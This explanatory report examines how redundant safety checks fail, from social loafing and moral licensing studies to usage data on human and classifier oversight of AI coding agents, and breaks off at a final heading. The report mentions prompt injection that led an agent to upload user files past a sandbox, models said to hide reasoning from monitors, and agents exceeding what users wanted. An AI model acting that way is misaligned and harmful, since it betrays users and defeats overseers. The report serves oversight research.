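Sagan calls risk compensation "overcompensation." He cites research finding that laws requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles increased poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could stop a seal called an O-ring from working. Thiokol's four senior managers supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them that there was a second O-ring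 behind the first. The cold disabled both rings, and the shuttle exploded.

The official inquiry put more emphasis on pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed NASA's rules about acceptable risk. The managers' reversal supports Sagan, since one of them later cited the second ring as the answer to the engineers' concern. Relying on the second ring would have been reasonable if the two rings had been independent, but the managers overlooked a common-mode failure. Challenger is therefore an example of false confidence as well as risk compensation.

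### Bunn's reply

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance, and added that a facility rushing to hire might overwork its guards or skimp on background checks. He argued that whether more guards help depends on the size of these effects, and that no public data existed on their size.

Sagan's example of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective. Each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn kept the starting point but had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by a percentage of its current level. If *n* guards, each with effectiveness *e*, succeed or fail independently, the effectiveness of the whole force is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The table gives the results.

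| Guards | Each added guard costs 15 points | Each added guard costs 15% | Each added guard costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With Sagan's numbers, the sixth guard makes the whole force useless. With a 15% reduction, the force is still much better than a single guard, and with a 5% reduction shirking hardly matters. Bunn thought percentage reductions were more plausible, because facilities around the world employ many guards and their managers evidently don't believe that each guard becomes worthless. That is weak evidence, since managers may not notice shirking until an attack.

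More guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if the force were larger. A larger force would also have enough people to post two guards at every critical point, so that no traitor could act alone.

Bunn suggested using the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already undergo to measure the effect of the number of guards. He acknowledged that guards know when a test is taking place and are unlikely to shirk during it.

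### A simulation of all three mechanisms

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a country that hires more guards whenever its nuclear sites or other risky facilities seem too insecure. He tested the effects of Sagan's three mechanisms separately and together.

Only common-mode failure reduced security by itself. As the guard force outgrew its managers' ability to supervise it, more infiltrators got in and security fell, so the authorities hired still more guards. Shirking alone wasted money without reducing security in the end, but it made infiltration worse because the authorities hired extra guards to make up for the lost effort. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security either. The authorities opened more risky facilities when they felt safe and used them less when they didn't. But over a longer period, this expansion used up the safety margin and left the system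 vulnerable to infiltrators.

The result for shirking depends on the assumption that guards never lose more than 45% of their effectiveness. Ghaffarzadegan's simulated country needs ten fully effective guards. If it hires 12, each is only 70% effective, so together they equal 8.4 fully effective guards. If it hires 20, each is 55% effective, and together they equal 11. A few extra guards therefore make the country less secure, and it recovers only by hiring many more. An organization that could add only two checkers would be less secure than if it had added none.

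In the simulation, expanding supervision along with the guard force kept security close to the desired level, even with all three mechanisms switched on.

### When two checkers do worse than one

If two independent checkers each miss a share *m* of dangerous cases, together they miss *m*². The pair does worse than one careful checker only if *m*² is higher than the careful checker's miss rate. If a careful checker misses 10%, each of the two would have to miss more than about 32% for the pair to do worse, compared with 46% for the three checkers in the earlier example.

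This can happen only if both checkers relax. If one stays careful and either can raise the alarm alone, the pair does at least as well as the careful checker would by itself, even if the other does nothing.

Checkers who copy each other have much less room for error. In the last column of the table, the second checker repeats the first one's verdict in half the cases and judges independently in the rest. The share that both miss is then (*m* + *m*²)/2.

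| One careful checker misses | Two independent checkers do worse if each misses more than | Two checkers do worse, with half of verdicts copied, if each misses more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 32% | 17% |
| 30% | 55% | 42% |
| 60% | 77% | 70% |

Two very reliable checkers working independently can each have nearly ten times their usual miss rate and together still let fewer errors through than one checker at the usual rate. If one copies half of the other's verdicts, doubling their miss rates is enough to cancel the benefit. Whether a second checker helps therefore depends on both how hard people work in pairs and whether they see each other's answers.

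### How much effort people save in groups

Psychologists call reduced effort in a group social loafing. In the late 19th century, the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann noticed that people pulled less hard on a rope together than alone, but this may have been because they pulled at different moments. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* describes how Ingham and colleagues tried in 1974 to separate poor coordination from lower motivation. Later studies that ruled out poor coordination still found less effort in groups, in tasks from clapping to watching a screen for signals.

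In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies and found that people put in less effort in groups than alone, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If effort follows a bell curve, a typical person in a group tries less hard than about two-thirds of people working alone. The effect was weaker or absent when others could evaluate each person's work, when people cared about the task, when each person contributed something different, and when people expected their colleagues to do badly.

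These conditions have mixed implications for how much effort safety reviewers make. Reviewers usually care about the work, and a company can see who approved what. But their checks duplicate one another by design, and a reviewer may have good reason to expect the other layers to work well.

*Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (Shepperd, 1993) describes an experiment by Norbert Kerr in which people pumped air toward a target. They pumped less if a capable partner was working hard, presumably because their own effort seemed unnecessary. They also pumped less if a capable partner was slacking, apparently because they didn't want to be exploited. One careless reviewer could therefore make others less careful, even those who don't trust the other layers.

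### Two people watching one machine

Some of the largest losses in checking effort occur when two people monitor automation at the same time. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automatic system, either alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, reviews two studies of this kind set in a simulated chemical plant. In both, people made fewer checks when they had a partner. In one, the two partners together checked no more of the machine's decisions than one person did alone.

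Two aviation studies found that two-person teams detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. The researchers suspected that each person had left some of the checking to the other, but they didn't measure how much effort each person made.

### One person checking after another

Pairs do better when they work in sequence. Cymek asked volunteers to search 320 images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. Only 32 images contained one, to match the rarity of cancers and weapons in real screening. The images were blurry except where a volunteer moved the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each image the volunteer searched and for how long.

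In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were half of a pair, but nobody could see a partner's results. People in pairs searched as much of each image as those working alone and took about as long.

| Inspectors | Targets found |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 40% |
| First member of a pair | 50% |
| Second member of a pair | 46% |
| Both members of a pair together | 71% |

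The differences between individuals could be due to chance, but the advantage of the pairs was clear. A pair would have found about 73% of the targets if its members' misses had been completely independent, and the actual rate was close enough to suggest that they nearly were. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 per pair compared with 1.6 for one person.

In the second experiment, second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors, as expected if they were shirking. They also raised fewer false alarms, and the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. In an earlier set of experiments on chemical quality control, second checkers who could see their partner's results also reduced their effort sharply, while those who couldn't see them did not. Pairs again found more defects than individuals,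 even when the second checker made less effort.

A partner's record seems to matter more than their reputation. People who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed an unreliable colleague did not. In another experiment, researchers told some inspectors that an expert had already examined the same images of a copper part. The supposed expert had found only 66% of the flaws, and these inspectors found as many flaws as those who were told nothing about their partner.

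Any improvement in the first layer could therefore make the people in the next layer less careful. If a classifier catches almost everything, its human reviewer has little reason to expect a miss.

### Double checks in hospitals

Evidence from real workplaces is less clear. Nurses and doctors often calculate a drug dose twice, but hospital staff have said in interviews that double-checking can weaken each person's sense of responsibility, and that people skip it when rushed or defer to a senior colleague. Deference is a form of copying, so it could undermine the second check even when both people are trying hard. But interviews can't measure how many wrong doses get through.

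Two radiologists often read the same mammogram. According to Cymek, some studies found that adding a second reading detected slightly more cancers than a single reading, another found no difference, and another found that false alarms outweighed the added detections. None of these studies measured effort, so shirking is only one possible explanation for the disappointing results. The second radiologist may have had trouble seeing the same cancers that the first one missed.

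### Inspecting after a robot

When a person reviews an AI system's work, the machine is the first checker. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied a similar situation in *Lean back or lean in?*, with 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others received boards that an industrial robot had supposedly inspected, with the defects already marked. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five. Its inspections were staged, but nobody expressed any doubt.

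The students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and those who followed the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered about the same area and spent about the same time, so the students with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. They also reported working just as hard as the others. A company that only tracks how long its reviewers spend on each case, or asks them how careful they are, could miss this kind of shirking.

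The experiment contained 96 defects in all. The table assumes that the students left the robot's correct marks in place.

| Inspection | Defects missed out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | about 19 |
| Robot alone | 5 |
| Robot, then a person as attentive as someone working alone | 0.8 |
| Robot, then a person as attentive as the students actually were | 1.7 |

The person's lower attention doubled the number of defects that got past both checkers, but adding the robot still reduced missed defects from about 19 to 1.7. The lower attention therefore offset only about 5% of the robot's benefit. The loss is larger for someone who already has the robot and is deciding whether to add a person, because the students working with the robot caught 22% fewer of the defects it missed than people working alone did.

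The study was small, and the difference in defects found was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The students also worked for only about 90 minutes, whereas a reviewer who had watched an AI system get everything right for months might relax much more, or might learn where it tends to fail.

### Ways to keep the second checker careful

Shepperd sorted remedies for low effort in groups into three kinds: rewarding people for their work, making each contribution necessary, and making it less burdensome to contribute. For safety reviewers, the simplest reward is credit for catching a problem, which requires a record of who caught it.

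Hiding the first checker's answer makes the second check more necessary. In Cymek's experiments and the earlier ones on chemicals, shirking in sequential checks appeared only when people could see a partner's results. The blind and open versions were separate experiments, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one. A study of mammograms found that blind second readings detected marginally more cancers but also produced slightly more false alarms. AI developers would struggle to hide the first result everywhere, because reviewers often see a conversation only after a classifier has flagged it. Developers could still mix in some unflagged conversations without telling reviewers which are which.

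Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a fake weapon into the image of a bag, because screeners are worse at finding things they rarely see. Seeded test cases like these could also keep a human reviewer from concluding that an AI reviewer never makes mistakes. The students in the robot experiment had no such warning before the robot's first miss. The copper experiment suggests that evidence of a partner's errors can outweigh a claim that the partner is an expert, although it didn't test seeding.

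At Meta, some code changes went to a whole team for review, and individual engineers tended to leave them to their colleagues. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that assigning a change to one person, chosen at random from the most suitable reviewers, reduced this problem, and Meta adopted the practice for all its engineers. The study covered only human reviewers. An AI reviewer that comments first could give a human reviewer another reason to leave the work to someone else, so assigning a named person might matter even more in that case.

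However, naming someone may not be enough. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) models a manager who sees whether a team succeeded but not who did what, and who doesn't want to punish an innocent person. If the whole team is responsible and it fails, the manager can't tell who should have acted and so blames nobody. The team members expect this, so they do nothing.

In the model, naming one person solves the problem only if the manager can't blame anyone else. Otherwise the manager has to guess again who was really at fault, and naming someone makes no difference. The named person must also be able to get help from colleagues, and must share the credit with them if the work succeeds.

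A company that records every reviewer's decisions knows more than this manager does, so it can hold each reviewer accountable without protecting the others from blame. The model applies better to an alert that nobody opened because two teams each left it to the other. In that case, the company would have to decide in advance which team's leader would be held accountable.

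## Evidence on moral hazard and moral licensing inside organizations

Some people inside a company may gain from taking a risk that is bad for everyone else (moral hazard), or feel that their good record entitles them to take it (moral licensing). They differ from a reviewer who relaxes because a colleague will check the same case, since that reviewer still wants someone to catch the error. Economic theory gives good reasons to expect moral hazard. Psychologists have run many experiments on moral licensing, but the evidence for it has weakened as the studies have improved. The AI company employees who have spoken up recently sound more frightened than complacent.

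### Who gains from a launch and who pays for a failure

Moral hazard can arise within one company when the people who push for a launch don't bear the cost if it fails. Suppose a launch would earn a company $3 million and its product team $100,000 in bonuses. A failure would cost the company $200 million, but the team would keep its bonuses. The company should launch only if the chance of failure is below 1.5%, but the team gains from launching however high that chance is, even if it judges the risk correctly.

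Car insurers reduce moral hazard with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. Deductibles work for small losses, such as scratched bumpers, but not for rare disasters. The company would have to charge the product team about $6.7 million for each failure to give the team the same break-even point as its own, and the team couldn't pay that much. A company may therefore give a separate safety team the power to delay a launch.

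If the safety team approves a launch that goes wrong, the product team can point to the approval and shift some of the blame. An engineer who notices something odd before the launch therefore has less reason to follow it up, and may assume that the safety team has already looked into it. This is moral hazard as well as social shirking, because the engineer also escapes some of the consequences of a mistake.

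*On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a 2020 NASA paper by Morris, Maddalon and Miner, describes two categories of moral hazard around machines that make their own decisions. In the first, the owner introduces a machine without accepting full responsibility for its failures. They imagine a seller who vouches for a drone's safety and doesn't mention that it often loses its navigation signal. The student who buys it flies it over a parade, and it lands on a flute player's head. If the seller had disclosed the fault and sold the drone "as is", they wouldn't count the sale as moral hazard. Within a company, a product team could do something similar by keeping a worrying test result from the people who approve launches.

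In the second category, people shift the risk to the machine by trusting it and taking less care around it. The NASA engineers apply this to the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its safety driver spent 36% of the drive watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators attributed this partly to complacency about automation. Morris and colleagues suggest that she felt comfortable leaving safety to the car because it had needed so little help.

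Morris and colleagues' second category looks more like risk compensation or false confidence than moral hazard, because a machine can't suffer a loss. Ordinary moral hazard may also have played a part in Arizona, since the car was a much greater danger to the pedestrian than to the driver. Morris and colleagues call their paper speculative. They use car insurance and the bank bailouts of 2007–2008 as illustrations, but don't measure how much more risk anyone took.

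### Why a good record leads to less care

People can also cut back on safety when they would bear the whole cost of an accident. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, model someone who runs a machine with a part that has an unknown chance of becoming defective. Before each run, the operator can pay for an inspection, and a more expensive inspection is more likely to catch a defect. Each run without a defect suggests that defects are rarer, so a cheaper inspection makes sense. The result requires only that inspections have diminishing returns and are more useful when defects are more likely.

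The less people know at the start, the more a period without defects reassures them. Suppose an expert and an operator both think the chance of a defect in a run is 10%. The expert holds this estimate as firmly as if it came from 10 defects in 100 runs. The operator, who has only heard the expert's figure, treats it as if it came from 1 defect in 10 runs. After 40 more runs without a defect, the expert's estimate falls to about 7% (10 in 140) and the operator's falls to 2% (1 in 50).

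In the table, an accident costs $10 million, an inspection costs $10,000, and each inspection catches half of the defects that earlier ones missed. Each person adds inspections as long as the next one reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

| Runs without a defect | Expert's estimate | Inspections the expert wants | Operator's estimate | Inspections the operator wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
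| 0 | 10% | 6 | 10% | 6 |
| 10 | 9% | 6 | 5% | 5 |
| 40 | 7% | 6 | 2% | 4 |

If the true chance of a defect is still 10%, going from six inspections to four raises the chance of an accident on each run from 0.16% to 0.63%. The operator's logic is sound, and saving the money would be right if the machine were as safe as it seemed.

Benoît and Dubra think that a safe record led people to underestimate the risk before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The official inquiry found that, after years without harm to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough had become a conviction. Benoît and Dubra see the same pattern before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, and estimates of the risk ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Even at 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance that all 24 flights would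 succeed, so the record couldn't rule out the higher figure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger inquiry, found that flight reviews had gradually become less strict. Reviewers often accepted a risk because an earlier flight had survived it.

New technologies are especially vulnerable to this problem because people have little other information to weigh against a run of successes, so an AI developer is more like the operator than the expert. But in the model, finding a defect during an inspection raises the estimate of danger as much as an accident does. A developer that counts every attack that got past its first safeguard should therefore stay more careful than one that counts only attacks that did damage.

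Career worries can also discourage people from warning about unlikely disasters. Benoît and Dubra model an elected official who receives private information about a danger and cares only about reelection. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening before the next election, a warning will look like poor judgment nine times out of ten, so the official does better to keep quiet and spend the money on something else. They put the chance of a Category 5 hurricane in the New Orleans area at 2.4% in any four-year period, so officials who neglected the levees would probably have looked prudent. A safety manager at an AI company could have the same incentive to keep quiet if senior executives judge warnings by whether the disaster happened rather than by the evidence for them.

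### Experiments on moral licensing

Moral licensing is a different explanation for risky behavior because it doesn't require people to avoid the consequences or misjudge the risk. In a classic experiment from Monin and Miller's *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), some participants first got the chance to reject openly sexist claims. When they then considered who would suit a job usually held by men, they were more inclined to prefer a man than participants who hadn't had that chance. In another, people who had picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for the next.

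Other researchers then reported licensing after many kinds of good deeds, including buying green products and just imagining a donation to charity. In 2015 Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If behavior follows a bell curve, a typical person acted worse after a good deed than about 62% of the comparison group.

That average may be too high, because journals prefer to publish positive results. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalyzed a later collection of studies. After fixing some errors, they found an average effect of 0.27. One correction for publication bias reduced this to 0.18, and another reduced it to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They thought the first corrected figure might be too high and the second too low.

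The most direct check is to repeat the experiments. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) repeated a random sample of studies that could run online, using 2.5 times as many participants and following plans registered in advance. The table covers 25 findings.

| Result | Original studies | Repeated studies |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing (good behavior, then worse) | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency (good behavior, then more of it) | 4% | 20% |
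| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The original studies were often far too small to detect effects of the size that Donnelly and colleagues found. A typical original study had only about an 11% chance of detecting one.

Replications of Monin and Miller's own experiments have had mixed results. One by many laboratories, with 3,134 participants, found an effect of 0.15, half the 2015 average. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent effect in *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), a study whose plan a journal reviewed before they collected any data.

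Moral licensing may depend on being observed. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) combines 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when other people could observe the participants and about zero when nobody could. That would explain why so many online replications failed, and it suggests that people behave worse when they expect others to give them the benefit of the doubt, regardless of their self-image. This explanation still needs a direct test, because the observed and unobserved experiments may have differed in other ways.

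If it is right, licensing should be a greater concern for companies than the online replications suggest, because companies publicize their good deeds. An AI developer known for safety research might expect less criticism for a risky decision than a rival with a worse reputation.

According to the review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2015), people tend to keep behaving well when they think about the values behind a good deed, and to feel licensed to behave worse when they think about the deed itself. If so, a team that dwells on the 40 safety tests it has finished would be more likely to relax than one that thinks about why it ran them. But this idea comes from the same body of research that held up poorly when Donnelly and colleagues repeated it.

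### Responsible companies and later misconduct

In a 2013 study, Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong looked for moral licensing in 49 Fortune 500 companies from 1996 to 2002. They chose companies whose chief executives had received enough press coverage for the researchers to assess their character. Companies that had behaved more responsibly tended to behave more irresponsibly later. In a summary for the University of California, Nealon puts the effect at roughly one harmful action for every five good ones. The effect was stronger at companies whose chief executives tried to project a moral image.

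The study is small and can't show that the good actions caused the bad ones. For instance, a company that expects trouble might invest in goodwill beforehand. The ratio also doesn't mean that responsible companies do more harm than good, because that depends on how much each action matters. The study covered corporate responsibility in general, so it provides little evidence on whether a company with a good safety record will test its next product less carefully.

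*Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation* reports that companies that exceeded their goals for social performance later did less good or more harm, while those that fell short improved. Chance could explain some of this, since an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. But the paper also reports experiments on managers that support its explanation that success improves managers' moral image of themselves, which makes them less strict about their later behavior.

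In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni tested the effect on employees by hiring more than 1,500 workers to transcribe images. They paid part of the wages in advance to make cheating tempting, according to the business school Chicago Booth. A worker could take the money and do nothing, or falsely report that an image was unreadable. The employer bore the cost, so the job already involved moral hazard. When the employer added a charitable donation, 24% more workers shirked.

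*CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* (Bouzzine and Lueg, 2022) reports that the moral licensing effect was strongest when the donation was in the worker's own name. By analogy, an AI researcher who has personally worked on safety might feel more licensed than a colleague who works for a company with a good reputation. But online workers doing a short job for a stranger have little reason to care how it turns out, whereas AI researchers have careers and colleagues to think about.

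Other evidence suggests that a responsible employer can make people behave better. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018), full-time US workers said they would be less likely to lie to a socially responsible employer, apparently because they would feel worse about it. These workers only reported what they would do, which is weaker evidence than the actual behavior of List and Momeni's workers. Still, Bouzzine and Lueg found too few studies that tested for licensing in companies to settle which effect is more common.

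### What employees of AI companies say

None of these studies measured moral licensing in an AI company. Employees' statements about the dangers of their own models are less direct evidence, but they are relevant to false confidence.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described the debates about this and said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

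Employees had been raising such concerns for months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. The researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September and had also worked at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, responded by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

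Many of these employees thought the layered safeguards would not make stronger models safe to release, which is evidence against complacency. Their worry also seems to have grown in response to bad news. A source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the Hugging Face incident began a broader change in how AI companies thought about building more powerful models safely. Benoît and Dubra's model would predict this, since a failure should raise people's estimate of the danger just as a quiet period lowers it.

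Two dozen sources are not a representative sample, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter or sign a letter. These sources were also talking mainly about unreleased models. The same people might be too confident about products already on the market, which have more safeguards and a longer record of use. A researcher who fears a catastrophe in general can also still skim a test report because another team will read it.

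The existence of a safety team is also weak evidence of how other employees treat risk. OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The team's job was to help ensure that highly capable AI benefits humanity. If other employees had been leaving the risks to that team, closing it might have made them more careful. The closure might also have removed the people most likely to object to a dangerous plan.

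Executives are harder to assess than staff. Some of Mills's sources feared executives would choose profits over safety, which would be moral hazard if other people bore most of the harm. Employees at several companies also thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, which would be false confidence.

Other insiders describe executives and senior staff as frightened. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon says many executives and senior researchers use sober language with the press but express fear in private. Both companies told Mills they were prepared to move more slowly, and Anthropic pointed to a training delay it had already accepted for security reasons.

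Fear doesn't rule out moral hazard, because an executive who judges the danger correctly could still release a system in the dangerous valley, where the developer gains and society loses. In September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. Marks blamed the companies' decision to keep building on commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

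Coxon's description of Anthropic comes closest to moral licensing. He said its staff understood the risks but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. People who think of themselves as the responsible ones might allow themselves risks they would condemn in a competitor. But if they are right that a rival would do worse, racing could be a sound decision unrelated to licensing.

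## Usage data on how people supervise AI agents and driver assistance

Most people who supervise AI systems are customers, not employees of AI companies. Programmers who let an agent edit files have to decide how closely to watch it, as do drivers whose cars can steer themselves. Usage data suggest that both groups check less, or check differently, as they get used to the technology. But the data rarely show that a safeguard caused the change, or that the change led to more harm.

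### Permission prompts and sandboxes

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned of "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. To address this, Anthropic added a sandbox that limits which folders the agent can change and which internet servers it can contact, and lets it work without asking within those limits.

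Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, and states that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight." This is deliberate risk compensation, since engineers removed human checks because another protection was in place. The change could still make users safer if they had been ignoring most of the removed prompts.

Sandboxes can also fail to block attacks. Claude Cowork, a similar product for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed that traffic. An outside security report showed that instructions in a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account without the sandbox blocking the upload. Anthropic has since fixed this vulnerability.

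### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts earlier in 2026 and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates show no sign that users are reading prompts more carefully, though people might do so when they get fewer of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modeling study, compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that a tired reviewer is more likely to approve a malicious action buried among the 500.

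Most commands are safe, so neither figure proves that users were careless. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send actions that would leave its sandbox to a separate AI reviewer instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this reviewer approved 99.1% of those actions. Because software doesn't get tired of prompts, that rate suggests that an attentive person might also approve nearly everything. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that Claude was proposing fewer bad commands.

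Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they will say no when they see a decision worth making, although many may just have wanted a different design. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the restrictions off.

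Both companies blame frustration and fatigue rather than a feeling of safety. If they are right, more prompts could reduce supervision even among people who don't trust the agent. Reassuring people less wouldn't help much, but fewer and clearer prompts might.

### New and experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by level of experience. A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

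| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude runs with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

The approval figures compare people with fewer than 50 sessions to people with about 750. One interpretation is that experienced users let the agent run because they have become less vigilant. Anthropic thinks they have changed strategy instead. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and interrupt it when something goes wrong.

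Experienced users' higher interruption rate supports Anthropic's interpretation, but less than it seems to, because new users can also stop an action by rejecting a prompt. If new users reject 3% of prompts, as users overall did in August, a turn with five prompts has about a 14% chance of at least one rejection. New users could therefore be intervening more often than experienced users, even though they interrupt less.

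The two groups may also have differed from the start. The study followed users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged roughly five a day. Such heavy users may already have been more comfortable with automation when they signed up.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per Claude session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Their increased trust seems justified in that a better agent needs less correction, but task success is an incomplete measure of safety because an agent can finish the work and delete something important along the way.

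Anthropic acknowledges that supervising an agent by interrupting it works only if the user is skilled and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off track. Noticing this becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands, and harder still when one person runs several agents at once.

To test whether vigilance decays, a developer could plant dangerous-looking but harmless commands in real sessions and record how many of these commands users stop before they would have done damage. If experienced users have only changed strategy, they should stop about as many as new users do. If they have become less vigilant, they should stop fewer or react too late. Timing matters because interrupting the agent can't restore a database it has already deleted. The developer would also need to follow the same people over time on similar tasks with the same model, because improvements in the model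 could otherwise hide a decline in attention.

### A classifier in place of the reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews risky actions so the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands review back to the user.

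In an early test, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic said auto mode was a big improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably a step backward for people who had carefully reviewed every action.

In the study Anthropic published in August, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

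| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, but they caught six. The testers therefore seem more likely to miss commands that the classifier also misses, although six is a small number.

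The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, and so could the reassurance of a long run of harmless prompts, as in Benoît and Dubra's model. The decline isn't evidence that people relax because of other safeguards, since the study didn't compare testers with and without them.

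Total harm also depends on how much people use auto mode. The testers let through 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so auto mode would lose its advantage if it led agents to attempt 7.8 times as many dangerous commands. Business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, a far smaller increase, but that figure counts finished work, not dangerous commands. Unattended agents may also do more damage before anyone notices.

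Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model identified serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often. Users also chose their own modes, and people may give different work to an unattended agent.

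OpenAI's figures for Codex follow a similar pattern. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the AI reviewer. The reviewer denied seven, and in four of those cases Codex found a safer way to continue. Only three actions reached a person. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped. But Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many of those cases people would have caught, so it's unclear from their data whether replacing the human reviewer made Codex safer.

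### Records from outside the developers

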